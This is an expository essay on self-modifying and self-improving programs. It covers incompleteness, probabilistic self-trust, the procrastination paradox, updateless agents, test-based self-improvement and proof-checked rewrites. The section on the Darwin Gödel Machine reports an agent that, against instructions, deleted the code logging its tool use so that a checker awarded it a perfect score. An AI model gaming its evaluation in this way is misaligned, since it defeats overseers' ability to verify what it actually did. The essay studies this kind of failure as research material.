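A program can toss coins to obtain true statements that its theory doesn't prove. The method relies on a theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in the 1970s about Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. For every sound theory that contains a little arithmetic, there is a number *c* such that the theory never proves that any particular string has complexity greater than *c*.

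A program can search the theory's proofs until it finds one of a statement "string *w* has complexity greater than *c*", and then print *w*. Only the number *c* varies in the program's text, and writing it takes about log *c* bits, so for large enough *c* the program is shorter than *c* bits. If it found such a proof, the string it printed would have complexity greater than *c*, because the theory is sound. But a program shorter than *c* bits can't print such a string, so the theory contains no such proof.

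Yet almost all long strings have high complexity. If a program tosses a coin *n* times, the chance that the resulting string has a complexity below *n* − 1,000 is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The program can therefore adopt the axiom "this string has a complexity of at least *n* − 1,000", which is almost certainly true and which, for large *n*, PA cannot prove.

Bienvenu, Romashchenko and colleagues (2013), in *The axiomatic power of Kolmogorov complexity*, asked whether such axioms lead to anything interesting. They let a program add any number of random axioms, of this kind or others, as long as it can prove an upper limit on the risk that each is false and these limits add up to at most a chosen ε. Their Theorem 1 shows that the method is safe, since the probability that the final theory contains a false statement is at most ε. Theorem 3 shows that the method is also nearly useless, because if PA doesn't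 already prove a given sentence, the probability that the random axioms will make it provable is at most ε.

Here is a small example of Theorem 3. Suppose PA proves that at most 10 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 lack a certain property. A program picks one of these numbers at random and adopts the axiom that it has the property. The chance that the axiom is false is at most 1 per cent. If a sentence φ follows from the axiom for 11 of the numbers, then PA already proves φ, because it can prove that at least one of those 11 has the property and that φ follows whichever one it is. So if PA doesn't prove φ, at most 10 choices lead to φ, and the chance of picking one is at most 1 per cent.

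If a program uses coin tosses to choose new axioms, its probability of obtaining the consistency of second-order arithmetic is no higher than the probability it is allowed of accepting something false. It does gain new theorems, but they vary with the tosses and are mostly about the strings those tosses produced.

Random axioms may still save time. An ordinary proof that replaces a proof that uses random axioms has to cover every choice that leads to φ, and can be exponentially longer as a result. Bienvenu and colleagues show that no method can always avoid such an increase unless two classes of computational problems, NP and PSPACE, are the same. This could matter for a gate that has to decide by a deadline.

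The weakness comes from choosing the strings at random, not from the subject of the axioms. One true complexity statement for each length *n* is enough to prove every true Π1 statement if the right string is chosen each time. But a program can add a true statement of this kind for most strings of every length and still have a weak theory.

### Whether any process could complete arithmetic

Gödel's first theorem only rules out completing PA with a program that lists axioms. Levin points out in *Forbidden Information* that this leaves a gap, because some tasks that no program can do are easy with random choices. One such task is printing long strings that can't be compressed to half their length. Like PA, one artificial theory can't be consistently completed by any program, but choosing one axiom at random from each of a series of pairs completes it with a probability of 99 per cent.

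For PA this is impossible, and Levin's theorem gives a reason that applies to more than dice. The theorem is about the information in one specific sequence, such as the binary expansion of Chaitin's number Ω, the probability that a program halts if coin tosses determine its bits. According to *Algorithmic information theory* (2008), anyone who knew the first 10,000 bits of Ω could tell which programs of fewer than 10,000 bits halt. They would run all programs side by side and add up the probabilities of those that have halted, until the total reaches the value given by the known bits. Any shorter program still running at that point will never halt, because halting would push the total above Ω.

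Levin measures what two texts *a* and *b* have in common by their mutual information,

*I*(*a* : *b*) = *K*(*a*) + *K*(*b*) − *K*(*a*, *b*),

which is the number of bits saved by describing them together. He then considers a universal yes-or-no program *u*, which can imitate every program that answers yes or no and which gives no answer on some inputs. Let *U* be any table that has an answer for every input of *n* bits and agrees with *u* wherever *u* answers. A consistent completion of PA supplies such a table, because it settles whether *u* answers "yes" on each input and is right whenever *u* really does answer. Theorem 1 states that

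*I*(*U* : ρ) ≥ *n* − *K*(*K*(*n*) | *n*) − a constant,

where ρ is the first *n* + *K*(*n*) bits of a number such as Ω. The term *K*(*K*(*n*) | *n*), the complexity of *K*(*n*) for somebody who knows *n*, is tiny compared with *n*. So every completion of PA contains almost *n* bits of information about this one sequence, for every *n*.

Computing and tossing coins are both poor sources of that information. Processing a text by an algorithm adds at most a constant amount, and the chance of gaining *k* bits from coin tosses is about 2⁻ᵏ. A program that tosses coins therefore produces a correct table for *n*-bit inputs with a probability of about 2⁻ⁿ, apart from a comparatively small factor, and completes PA with probability zero.

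Levin proposes an Independence Postulate to cover every other process, including human thought. Let X be a sequence defined by an *n*-bit mathematical statement, and Y a sequence that can be located in the physical world with *k* bits of instructions. Under the postulate, their mutual information *I*(X : Y) is less than *k* + *n* + *c*, for some small constant *c*. A completion of PA would have infinite mutual information with Ω, so *Deep Π⁰₁ Classes* (2014) concludes that no completion is physically obtainable if the postulate holds. Dialectical systems are no exception, because at any time a physical system has printed only provisional sentences.

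Levin compares the postulate, which he doesn't claim to have proved, to the principle that nobody can generate power from uniform heat. He argues that scientists explain complicated processes by simpler ones, that the known simple processes are all either deterministic or random, and that neither kind adds information about a chosen target. A basic process that adds such information could exist, but there is no evidence of one.

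Even if the postulate is true, it rules out only a complete theory, not any particular new axiom. "Second-order arithmetic is consistent" and its negation have almost the same wording, so picking the true one takes one bit of information.

### Information and strength

From his theorem, Chaitin concluded more broadly that a twenty-pound theorem cannot come from "ten pounds of axioms", where the weight of the axioms is their complexity. If that were right, a program could strengthen its theory only as fast as it took in information.

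Raatikainen (1998), in *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem*, showed that the complexity of a theory's axioms does not indicate what the theory can prove. A huge, irregular list of equations such as 5 = 5 can be arbitrarily complex, yet all of them follow from the single axiom that everything equals itself. The axioms of ZFC also seem simpler than those of primitive recursive arithmetic, a far weaker theory.

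The limit in Chaitin's theorem does not measure a theory's strength. It depends on the order in which we number programs, and specifically on the first program that never halts but that the theory cannot prove never halts. Raatikainen constructs a numbering for which the limit is zero in every sound theory from Robinson arithmetic to ZFC. Under any numbering, we can give Robinson arithmetic a higher limit than second-order arithmetic by adding finitely many true statements that particular programs never halt. The resulting theory still proves hardly any mathematics.

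The slogan also confuses the complexity of a sentence with the complexity of the object it describes. "This string has a complexity above a million" is a short sentence about a complicated object, and a theory only has to prove the sentence. In *Re: Chaitin*, a mailing-list reply, Raatikainen allowed that complexity may set some upper bound on strength, but doubted that the bound is interesting. *On Chaitin's Heuristic Principle and Halting Probability* (2023) reports that nobody has found a satisfactory measure to rescue the slogan, and tries to save as much of it as logic permits.

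So we can infer little about how strong a later program's theory can be from the limit on how much information the program can contain. A short program that lists all sentences in order will soon reach the one stating that second-order arithmetic is consistent, but it has no basis for keeping that sentence and rejecting its negation.

### Axioms from outside

New input can supply the missing information. The sorter's programmers could send it the axiom that second-order arithmetic is consistent, and its gate could then approve versions it used to reject. But the sorter would have no more evidence for that axiom than for any other message it receives.

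If a message comes with a proof in the sorter's own theory, the sorter can check it without trusting the source, but the proof adds no theorems and only saves the sorter the search. The case of a proof in a stronger theory is less simple. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's AI model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines long, written in the language Lean, and that independent mathematicians verified it with several proof checkers.

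Lean's logic is much stronger than PA. A program that reasons in PA could check all 17 million lines and conclude that Lean's logic proves the hypothesis. To conclude that the hypothesis is true, it would also have to assume that Lean's logic is consistent. That assumption is enough because the hypothesis is equivalent to a Π1 statement. PA can't prove that Lean's logic is consistent, so the programmers would have to build in the assumption.

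A message without any proof is even harder to check. Suppose somebody sends a program what they say are the first 10,000 bits of Ω. If the number is too low, the total probability of the programs found to halt will eventually exceed it and reveal the error, but by then the program may have declared that some of those programs never halt. If the number is too high, the total never reaches it, and the program waits for ever because it can't tell this number from a correct one that takes a very long time to reach.

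The programmers could have the program accept any axiom that carries their signature. The program would not have to judge the axioms itself, but it would be only as reliable as the people who sign them. The signature rule is also part of the program's criterion for accepting changes, so a rewrite that alters the rule could let in axioms from anyone.

### Whether people can see what no program can prove

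The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose in 1989, that Gödel's theorems separate people from machines. On their argument, a machine that lists mathematical truths cannot prove that its own theory is consistent, but we can see that it is, so we know a truth that the machine cannot prove. They concluded that no machine can match us, since the same argument works for every machine.

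Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, points out that the argument shows only that if we know a theory to be correct, then we know something it cannot prove. We do not know whether many theories are correct. His example was PA plus the Riemann hypothesis, which is consistent exactly when the hypothesis is true. When Koellner wrote, nobody knew whether the hypothesis was true. People know now because of a proof, not from inspecting the theory.

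No program can tell which Π1 statements are true, so no program can tell which theories are consistent. Replying that an ideal mathematician would eventually find out whether each theory is consistent would therefore assume the conclusion, that the mathematician can do something no program can.

Gödel concluded more carefully in 1951 that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, even within pure mathematics, or no human proof could ever settle some problems about whole-number solutions of equations, or both. Suppose that everything an ideal mathematician could prove is true, and that some machine lists exactly those statements. By the incompleteness theorem, the list omits some truth of arithmetic. The mathematician can't prove that truth, because it isn't on the list, or its negation, because the negation is false.

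Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine but didn't think he could prove it, and later work suggests why. William Reinhardt devised axioms for truth, proof in a theory, and provability by an ideal mathematician. The system proves Gödel's disjunction, but Reinhardt showed that it is also consistent with the ideal mathematician being a machine. Timothy Carlson showed that the mathematician could even know that it is a machine. The axioms rule out only its knowing which machine it is. Koellner concludes that no argument from these axioms can establish that the mind is not a machine, and that the axioms seem to include everything Lucas and Penrose assume.

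According to Gödel, if a machine is equivalent to our mathematical insight, then either we don't know its exact specification or we don't know that it works correctly. A program that can obtain its own text knows its specification, so it can't know that everything it proves is correct. People have no such text to read, which may be why their own soundness seems obvious to them. Carlson's result shows that this confidence is consistent with being a machine.

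Programs can create axioms, not only modify them, if creating an axiom means adopting a statement that doesn't follow from the earlier ones. The soundness schema is one such statement, and a coin-tossing program's statement about its string is another. Under a stricter definition, an axiom is created only if the creator's initial state and later inputs don't determine it. No program creates axioms in that sense, but the incompleteness theorems don't show that people do.

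In 1961 Gödel distinguished people from machines, writing that a machine cannot imitate the "becoming evident of more and more new axioms". He thought it possible that this process would let people answer every clear mathematical question. If Levin's postulate is true, neither people nor programs can do that, but either could still discover that second-order arithmetic is consistent if the evidence is good enough.

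## Trusting a successor on probability or tests

A program could also approve a successor without proving that the successor is right, if it is confident enough that it is. That confidence could come from what the program already believes, or from running the successor on trial and measuring the results.

### Probabilities that refer to themselves

No consistent theory can define truth for all its own sentences, because it could then state the liar paradox. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed that a theory can come very close to describing its own probabilities. In an excerpt in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), they argue that using probability instead of truth loses very little, since most meaningful statements call for probabilities anyway.

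*Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* describes a function P that gives every sentence a probability, and gives probability 1 to every theorem of some starting theory, such as ZFC. P must be coherent, meaning that we can assign weights to the structures the sentences might describe so that P(φ) is the total weight of the structures in which φ is true. The language contains a symbol for P, so sentences can mention their own probabilities.

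Ideally, P would describe itself exactly. For every sentence φ and all fractions *a* and *b*, we would have

*a* < P(φ) < *b* if and only if P(*a* < P(φ) < *b*) = 1.

No coherent P can meet this condition. Let G be the sentence "P(G) < 1". If P(G) is less than 1, then by the condition "P(G) < 1" has probability 1. That sentence is G, so P(G) = 1, which is a contradiction. If P(G) is 1, then "P(G) < 1" has probability 1 because it is G, and by the condition it is true, which is also a contradiction.

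Christiano and his co-authors kept only one direction: if *a* < P(φ) < *b*, then P(*a* < P(φ) < *b*) = 1. P(G) can now be 1. The false statement "P(G) < 1" then has probability 1, but so do "P(G) > 0.99", "P(G) > 0.999" and so on. P's error about P(G) is therefore smaller than any positive number. Similarly, the sentence "This sentence has probability below 1/2" has probability exactly 1/2. P gives probability 1 to the statement that this value lies between 0.499 and 0.501, but only 1/2 to the statement that it is below 1/2.

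The proof that such a P exists maps each candidate to the set of coherent functions that would describe it correctly. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem implies that some candidate belongs to its own set. As Yudkowsky noted in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, this shows that P exists but not how to compute it.

P also can't assign probability 1 to the general condition that it satisfies. Suppose it did, and also assigned probability 1 to its own coherence. P already assigns probability 1 to "P(G) < 1", so applying the condition to that statement would give probability 1 to "P(G) = 1" as well, and the two statements contradict each other. An agent with these beliefs is right about each of its probabilities, up to the tiny error, but it can't believe that it is always right about them.

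### The button is still not pressed

The tiny error is enough to bring back the procrastination paradox, as Fallenstein showed in the report *Procrastination in probabilistic logic*. Fallenstein and Soares write that the paradox takes almost the same form as it does for agents that use proofs.

In a simplified version, there is one agent for each time step, and each presses the button unless P gives probability 1 to the sentence "some agent presses the button". The sentence is then true exactly when its probability is below 1, so it behaves like G. Its probability is therefore 1, and no agent presses the button. If each agent instead presses only when the probability is below some lower threshold, such as 0.99, the probability equals that threshold and still no agent presses.

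*Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* makes a similar argument. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about how likely a program is to give a certain output, even if the program consults the oracle itself. Let Bᵢ be the statement that agent *i* or some later agent presses the button. Agent *i* must press if the probability of Bᵢ₊₁ is below 1, and may do anything otherwise.

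Suppose some Bᵢ had a probability below 1. Then Bᵢ₊₁ would too, because Bᵢ is true whenever Bᵢ₊₁ is. Agent *i* would therefore have to press, which would make Bᵢ certain. So every Bᵢ has probability 1. But then no agent has to press, and the oracle's answers are consistent even if none ever does.

Fallenstein suggested restricting the agents to goals for which actions matter very little if they come late enough. For example, suppose pressing the button now is worth 1, and every step of delay multiplies the value by 0.9. Waiting can then be worth at most 0.9, however much an agent trusts its successors, so it presses at once. This restriction excludes some goals that people may have, because it requires that a good civilisation that lasts long enough and then ends be worth almost as much as one that never ends.

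In a discussion of the reflective-oracle argument, one reader doubted that the paradox matters, since endless delay can't happen in a finite universe. If every agent knows which step is the last, the last agent has nobody to rely on and presses the button. The reply was that the paradox shows a conflict between wanting each agent in a series to trust the next and wanting their beliefs about the outcome to be true.

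### Trust in later beliefs

The function P reflects unlimited computation, but a real program has to revise its probabilities as it calculates, even for mathematical statements, whose truth never changes. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes an algorithm that does this. Each day it publishes a list of probabilities, which it treats as prices for bets. It sets them so that no efficiently computable betting strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Programs with this property are called logical inductors.

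Ordinary probability theory requires some trust in later beliefs. If a detective knows tomorrow's evidence will convince her that Miss Scarlet is the murderer, she should be convinced today. If she thinks the evidence is equally likely to leave her 90 per cent or 30 per cent sure, she should be 60 per cent sure now, the average of the two. Logical inductors come to satisfy the same rule when only further computation will change their probabilities.

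The self-trust theorem in *Logical Induction* goes further. Roughly, if an inductor assumes that it will later give φ a probability above *p*, it now gives φ a probability of at least about *p*. This resembles the soundness schema, with "I will later be at least 90 per cent sure of φ" in place of "φ is provable". The theorem avoids paradox partly by blurring the threshold, so the assumption counts fully only when the later probability is clearly above *p*.

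This kind of trust gives an agent a reason to leave decisions to its later self. Suppose a sorter will have to choose between two new comparison routines, and now gives each a 50 per cent chance of being correct. It expects more analysis to move each estimate to either 90 per cent or 10 per cent, with equal chances and independently. If it chooses now, it has a 50 per cent chance of getting a correct routine. If it waits, there is a 75 per cent chance that at least one estimate will rise to 90 per cent, so its chance of choosing a correct routine is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70 per cent. The calculation works only if the sorter trusts its later estimates.

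But the theorem doesn't ensure that an agent will approve its successor. It applies only in the long run and gives no date by which the trust will be justified. It also concerns an inductor's trust in its own later beliefs, not in those of a different program. To choose an action, an agent must estimate what would happen under each alternative, including those it never takes, but a bet on an action's outcome is called off if the agent does something else. An agent that wrongly expects a good successor to fail may therefore never install it, and so never lose the bets that would correct the mistake.

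### Agents with no reason to rewrite themselves

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) look for conditions under which an agent that maximises expected utility has no reason to change itself. They hope such results will eventually help explain when people can trust AI systems and when an AI system would let people correct it.

Their agents use updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. A UDT agent takes the action that it would have wanted to commit to before it knew what situation it would be in. In the standard example, a being that can predict the agent perfectly tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the being asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the being pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads.

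An agent that considers only what it can still gain will refuse to pay once it sees heads. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45, so the agent would have preferred to rewrite itself in advance to pay. A UDT agent pays without having to rewrite itself.

In UDT 1.1, the later version of the theory, an agent chooses a complete policy, which gives a response to every possible observation. Demski and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that such an agent never strictly prefers a policy that includes self-modification, provided that the world responds only to its outward behaviour. The proof is short because, for any self-modifying policy, another policy produces the same behaviour without modifications. They find this result unsatisfying because the agent works out all its future choices at once. A more realistic result would show that an agent can trust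 a successor whose choices it can't predict.

The original version, UDT 1.0, works out each response separately, when the agent needs it, and this can go wrong. Suppose an agent has to press a red or a green button twice, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it believes that it will probably press red on the other occasion, it presses red on this one too, and would do better to rewrite itself.

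Theorem 3 gives conditions that rule out such cases. Suppose that in the morning an agent can rewire itself to give a particular response in the evening. Demski and colleagues assume that each modification fixes only one response, which can't itself be another modification. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Rewiring is worth exactly as much as pretending to rewire and then giving the same response in the evening anyway. They call this assumption Fine-Grained Fairness.
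2. That is worth no more than the best pair of choices, which consists of a morning action without rewiring and an evening response.
3. Suppose the agent will give whatever evening response belongs to the best pair. Even without knowing which response that is, it expects to do at least as well as the best pair would. This is called Faith in Joint Argmax.
4. A search for the best evening response by itself would find the same response. This is Action Coordination.
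5. The agent knows that in the evening it will search for the best response and give it. This is Knowledge of Decision Procedure.

So the best morning action without rewiring is worth at least as much as rewiring. The agent only has to know how it will decide in the evening, not what it will do.

The third step largely takes the place of the soundness schema used for agents that rely on proofs. Demski and colleagues admit that it is a strong assumption, and compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. The proof also requires the agent to assign probabilities to its own probabilities. The 2013 construction could supply these, but no practical program can compute it.

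The theorem also covers only modifications that change one response at a time. This limit is severe, since a sorter that installs a new sorting routine changes its response to almost every list. Demski and colleagues expect that future theorems can relax the limit but not remove it. An agent never sees all the consequences of a permanent change to infinitely many responses, so it can't learn from experience how well the change works out.

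### From ideal beliefs to learned ones

Logical induction, an obvious way to make these agents more realistic, doesn't fit well with UDT. A UDT agent acts on its earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything because it has done little computation by then.

Demski and colleagues show how a UDT agent should treat better information, using a variation of the coin example in which the coin may be biased and the agent first sees some practice tosses. If the being asks only what the agent would do after seeing those same tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the bias, and pay if the probability of heads is below 10/11. If the being averages over every set of practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them and pay. A UDT agent with good initial beliefs gets both cases right. Nobody has yet found conditions that make a logical inductor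 treat the results of its own calculations this way.

Sentence length is also a problem. When a program learns by thinking, the relevant observation is its entire state of belief. But a sentence listing all of an inductor's current probabilities is much longer than any sentence it has assigned a probability so far. Sam Eisenstat proposed a version of logical induction with extra rules for such long sentences. Demski and colleagues conjecture that this and a few other conditions would be enough for a more realistic theorem.

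*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* extends their work, first to the case where the agent is slightly wrong about the value of its later choice. If the third step of the proof holds only to within an error ε, the agent may prefer rewiring, but by at most ε. The later steps don't magnify this error, though any errors in the fourth and fifth steps add to it. If the three errors are 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, no modification can look better than the best alternative by more than 0.04.

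The extension then considers an agent that makes the same decisions repeatedly and learns from the results. The agent keeps testing any strategy whose predicted payoff is higher than what the agent currently expects to earn, unless the strategy has a poor record. Under the extension's conditions, the average error over all rounds so far approaches zero.

An agent can keep making mistakes forever even if its average error approaches zero. Suppose it overvalues some modification by 0.2 in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. After a million rounds it has made 20 such mistakes, and its average error is only 0.000004. But one mistake may be enough to make a program rewrite itself permanently, so the theorem is more reassuring for changes that the agent can reverse. The theorem also doesn't show how errors would build up over a long series of successors, since it concerns one agent deciding whether to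 fix one of its own responses.

One version of the result needs a further assumption, that the agent's choice in the morning doesn't affect the probabilities of its evening responses. Here is an example of what can go wrong without it:

| Morning action | Value if evening response is A | Value if evening response is B |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Y | 0.8 | 0.1 |

X is better than Y whatever happens in the evening. But if the agent always follows X with B and Y with A, X is worth 0.2 and Y is worth 0.8. The agent would then choose Y, although X followed by A would be best.

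The extension offers two ways to drop this assumption. The agent can restrict itself to situations in which its actual morning choice is best for every evening response, and check this from its own estimates. It will then have no lasting reason to modify itself, but it may miss the best policy. Alternatively, it can commit to trying every combination of actions infinitely often, though less and less frequently. This leads to the best average result, and the agent can test the effects of a modification by pretending to make it. But it must also try every harmful combination of ordinary actions, and an agent that acts only once can't use this method.

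In both cases, the modified agent keeps using the same system of beliefs. The extension leaves open what happens when a successor has its own system, which is the case that matters most for a program whose goal is a successor with better judgement.

### Programs that test their successors

A simpler approach is to build a new version, test it and keep it if it does well. The sorter's gate did this with its thousand test lists. If those lists are a random sample of what users will send, and a version sorts all of them correctly, we can be about 95 per cent confident that it fails on fewer than 0.3 per cent of users' lists. A version with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5 per cent chance of passing.

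Repeated attempts weaken this evidence. A version that fails on 0.5 per cent of lists has about a 0.7 per cent chance of passing the test. If a program proposes a thousand versions with that failure rate, about seven will pass. To remain equally reliable, the gate has to use new test lists for each proposal, or many more lists. Even then, the program may produce a version that passes by a method unrelated to sorting.

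The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues presented in 2025, applies this approach to AI agents that write software. It is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine but replaces proof with tests. Its inventors wrote that proving most changes beneficial is impossible in practice.

Each agent is ordinary program code that gives a language model instructions and tools. The system starts with one agent and keeps an archive of its descendants. At each step it picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The parent examines a record of a task and proposes a change to its own code. The system then tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

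The archive lets the system keep a change that doesn't immediately help. Some ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their parents, and a rule that accepted only higher scores would have rejected them.

In the 2025 experiments, the share of tasks solved rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The agents had added better tools for viewing and editing files, and a way to compare several attempted solutions. These gains came entirely from changes to the code around the language model. The model, the benchmarks, and the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive stayed the same.

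Keeping the evaluation fixed didn't prevent the agents from gaming it. In a separate experiment, the researchers tried to stop agents from claiming to have used tools, such as software tests, when they hadn't. A checking program compared the agents' claims with markers that appeared in the log whenever an agent used a tool. Although it had been instructed not to, one agent removed the code that printed the markers. The checker then had nothing to compare the claims with, and the agent got a perfect score. This was much like the sorter emptying its test file, except that this agent left the test alone and removed the evidence the test relied on.

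Zhang and colleagues, who developed the theory of introspective programs, describe two later variants in their review of self-improving systems. One of these, the Huxley Gödel Machine, rates an agent by its descendants' performance as well as its own. Suppose one agent solves 40 per cent of tasks but its offspring solve only about 35 per cent, while another solves 35 per cent and its offspring solve 45 per cent. The second is probably the better one to develop further. This method statistically estimates the value of a rewrite, including all the later rewrites it makes possible, whereas Schmidhuber's machine has to prove that value.

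The Red Queen Gödel Machine, which Iacob and colleagues introduced in 2026, also changes the evaluators. Agents and evaluators develop together in limited periods, so that the standard for the agents isn't constantly changing. Changing the evaluators may help when an old test has become too easy or agents have learned to exploit it. But a higher score from a new evaluator doesn't show that an agent has improved by the old standard. Checking that requires keeping the old evaluator and running it again.

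The Darwin Gödel Machine still relies on benchmarks that people designed. Zhang and colleagues explain this by citing Huang and colleagues, who found in 2024 that language models without outside feedback couldn't reliably correct their own reasoning and often made their answers worse. An outside test also limits what the system can improve, because selecting changes by their score doesn't favor keeping abilities that the test doesn't measure. The earlier six-task example shows the reverse problem of drift, since every accepted change raised the measured score and lowered the true one.

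### What cheaper proofs change

Machine-checked proof has become much more practical since 2025. Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, argues that programs that rewrite themselves had a bad reputation mainly because nobody could check their changes. Language models can now propose a change along with a proof that it preserves the properties the designers require. A small, trusted program then checks the proof, so nobody has to trust the model.

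Amin's example is a series of interpreters, each running the one below it. A program can change the rule its own interpreter uses to apply functions to numbers, but only with a proof that Lean accepts. The new rule must be a conservative extension, which here means that everything the old interpreter could do still gives the same result.

In this language, (+ 1 2) means 1 + 2. Normally (2 3 4) means nothing, because 2 is not a function. One accepted change makes a number in first position multiply the numbers after it, so that (2 3 4) gives 24 and (+ 1 2) still gives 3. The gate rejects a change that would double every numerical result, because no proof could show that it preserves the old results.

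A program may also change a gate's requirements if the change passes the gate one level up. This is more flexible than the sorter's fixed gate, though Lean's proof checker never changes. As with Milawa, each proof compares a new rule with an old one, so nobody needs to prove that the whole system is sound.

A gate like this could have helped the Darwin Gödel Machine. Its designers could have required a proof that every tool use still leaves a marker in the log, and the agent that removed the markers would have failed. They could also have required proofs that a new editing tool never changes the wrong file, or that an agent stays within its time limit. In 2025 such proofs might have taken more effort than they were worth for a system that tries many small changes. If a language model can write them with little effort, a program can require one with every change.

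Even if proofs become easier to produce, designers who want a better agent still have to decide what to prove. Amin's gate checks only that a change preserves old results, so a change can pass without improving anything. For a sorter, "better" can be defined exactly as faster and still correct, but for an agent that repairs software, it depends on what the software's users want, which problems they will have in future and how a language model will respond to those problems. Nobody has a formal statement that captures all this. A proof could establish that an agent will score higher on a particular benchmark, but running the benchmark is easier and gives the same information.

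A program can still combine the two methods by requiring proof that a change preserves certain properties and using tests to judge whether the change is an improvement. A wrong test result then can't compromise the proven properties. But if one of those properties is that every later version will choose its own changes well, the parent again needs to trust proofs that nobody has found yet. Making proofs easier to find doesn't solve this, because by Löb's theorem a consistent theory can't prove in general that its own proofs can be trusted.
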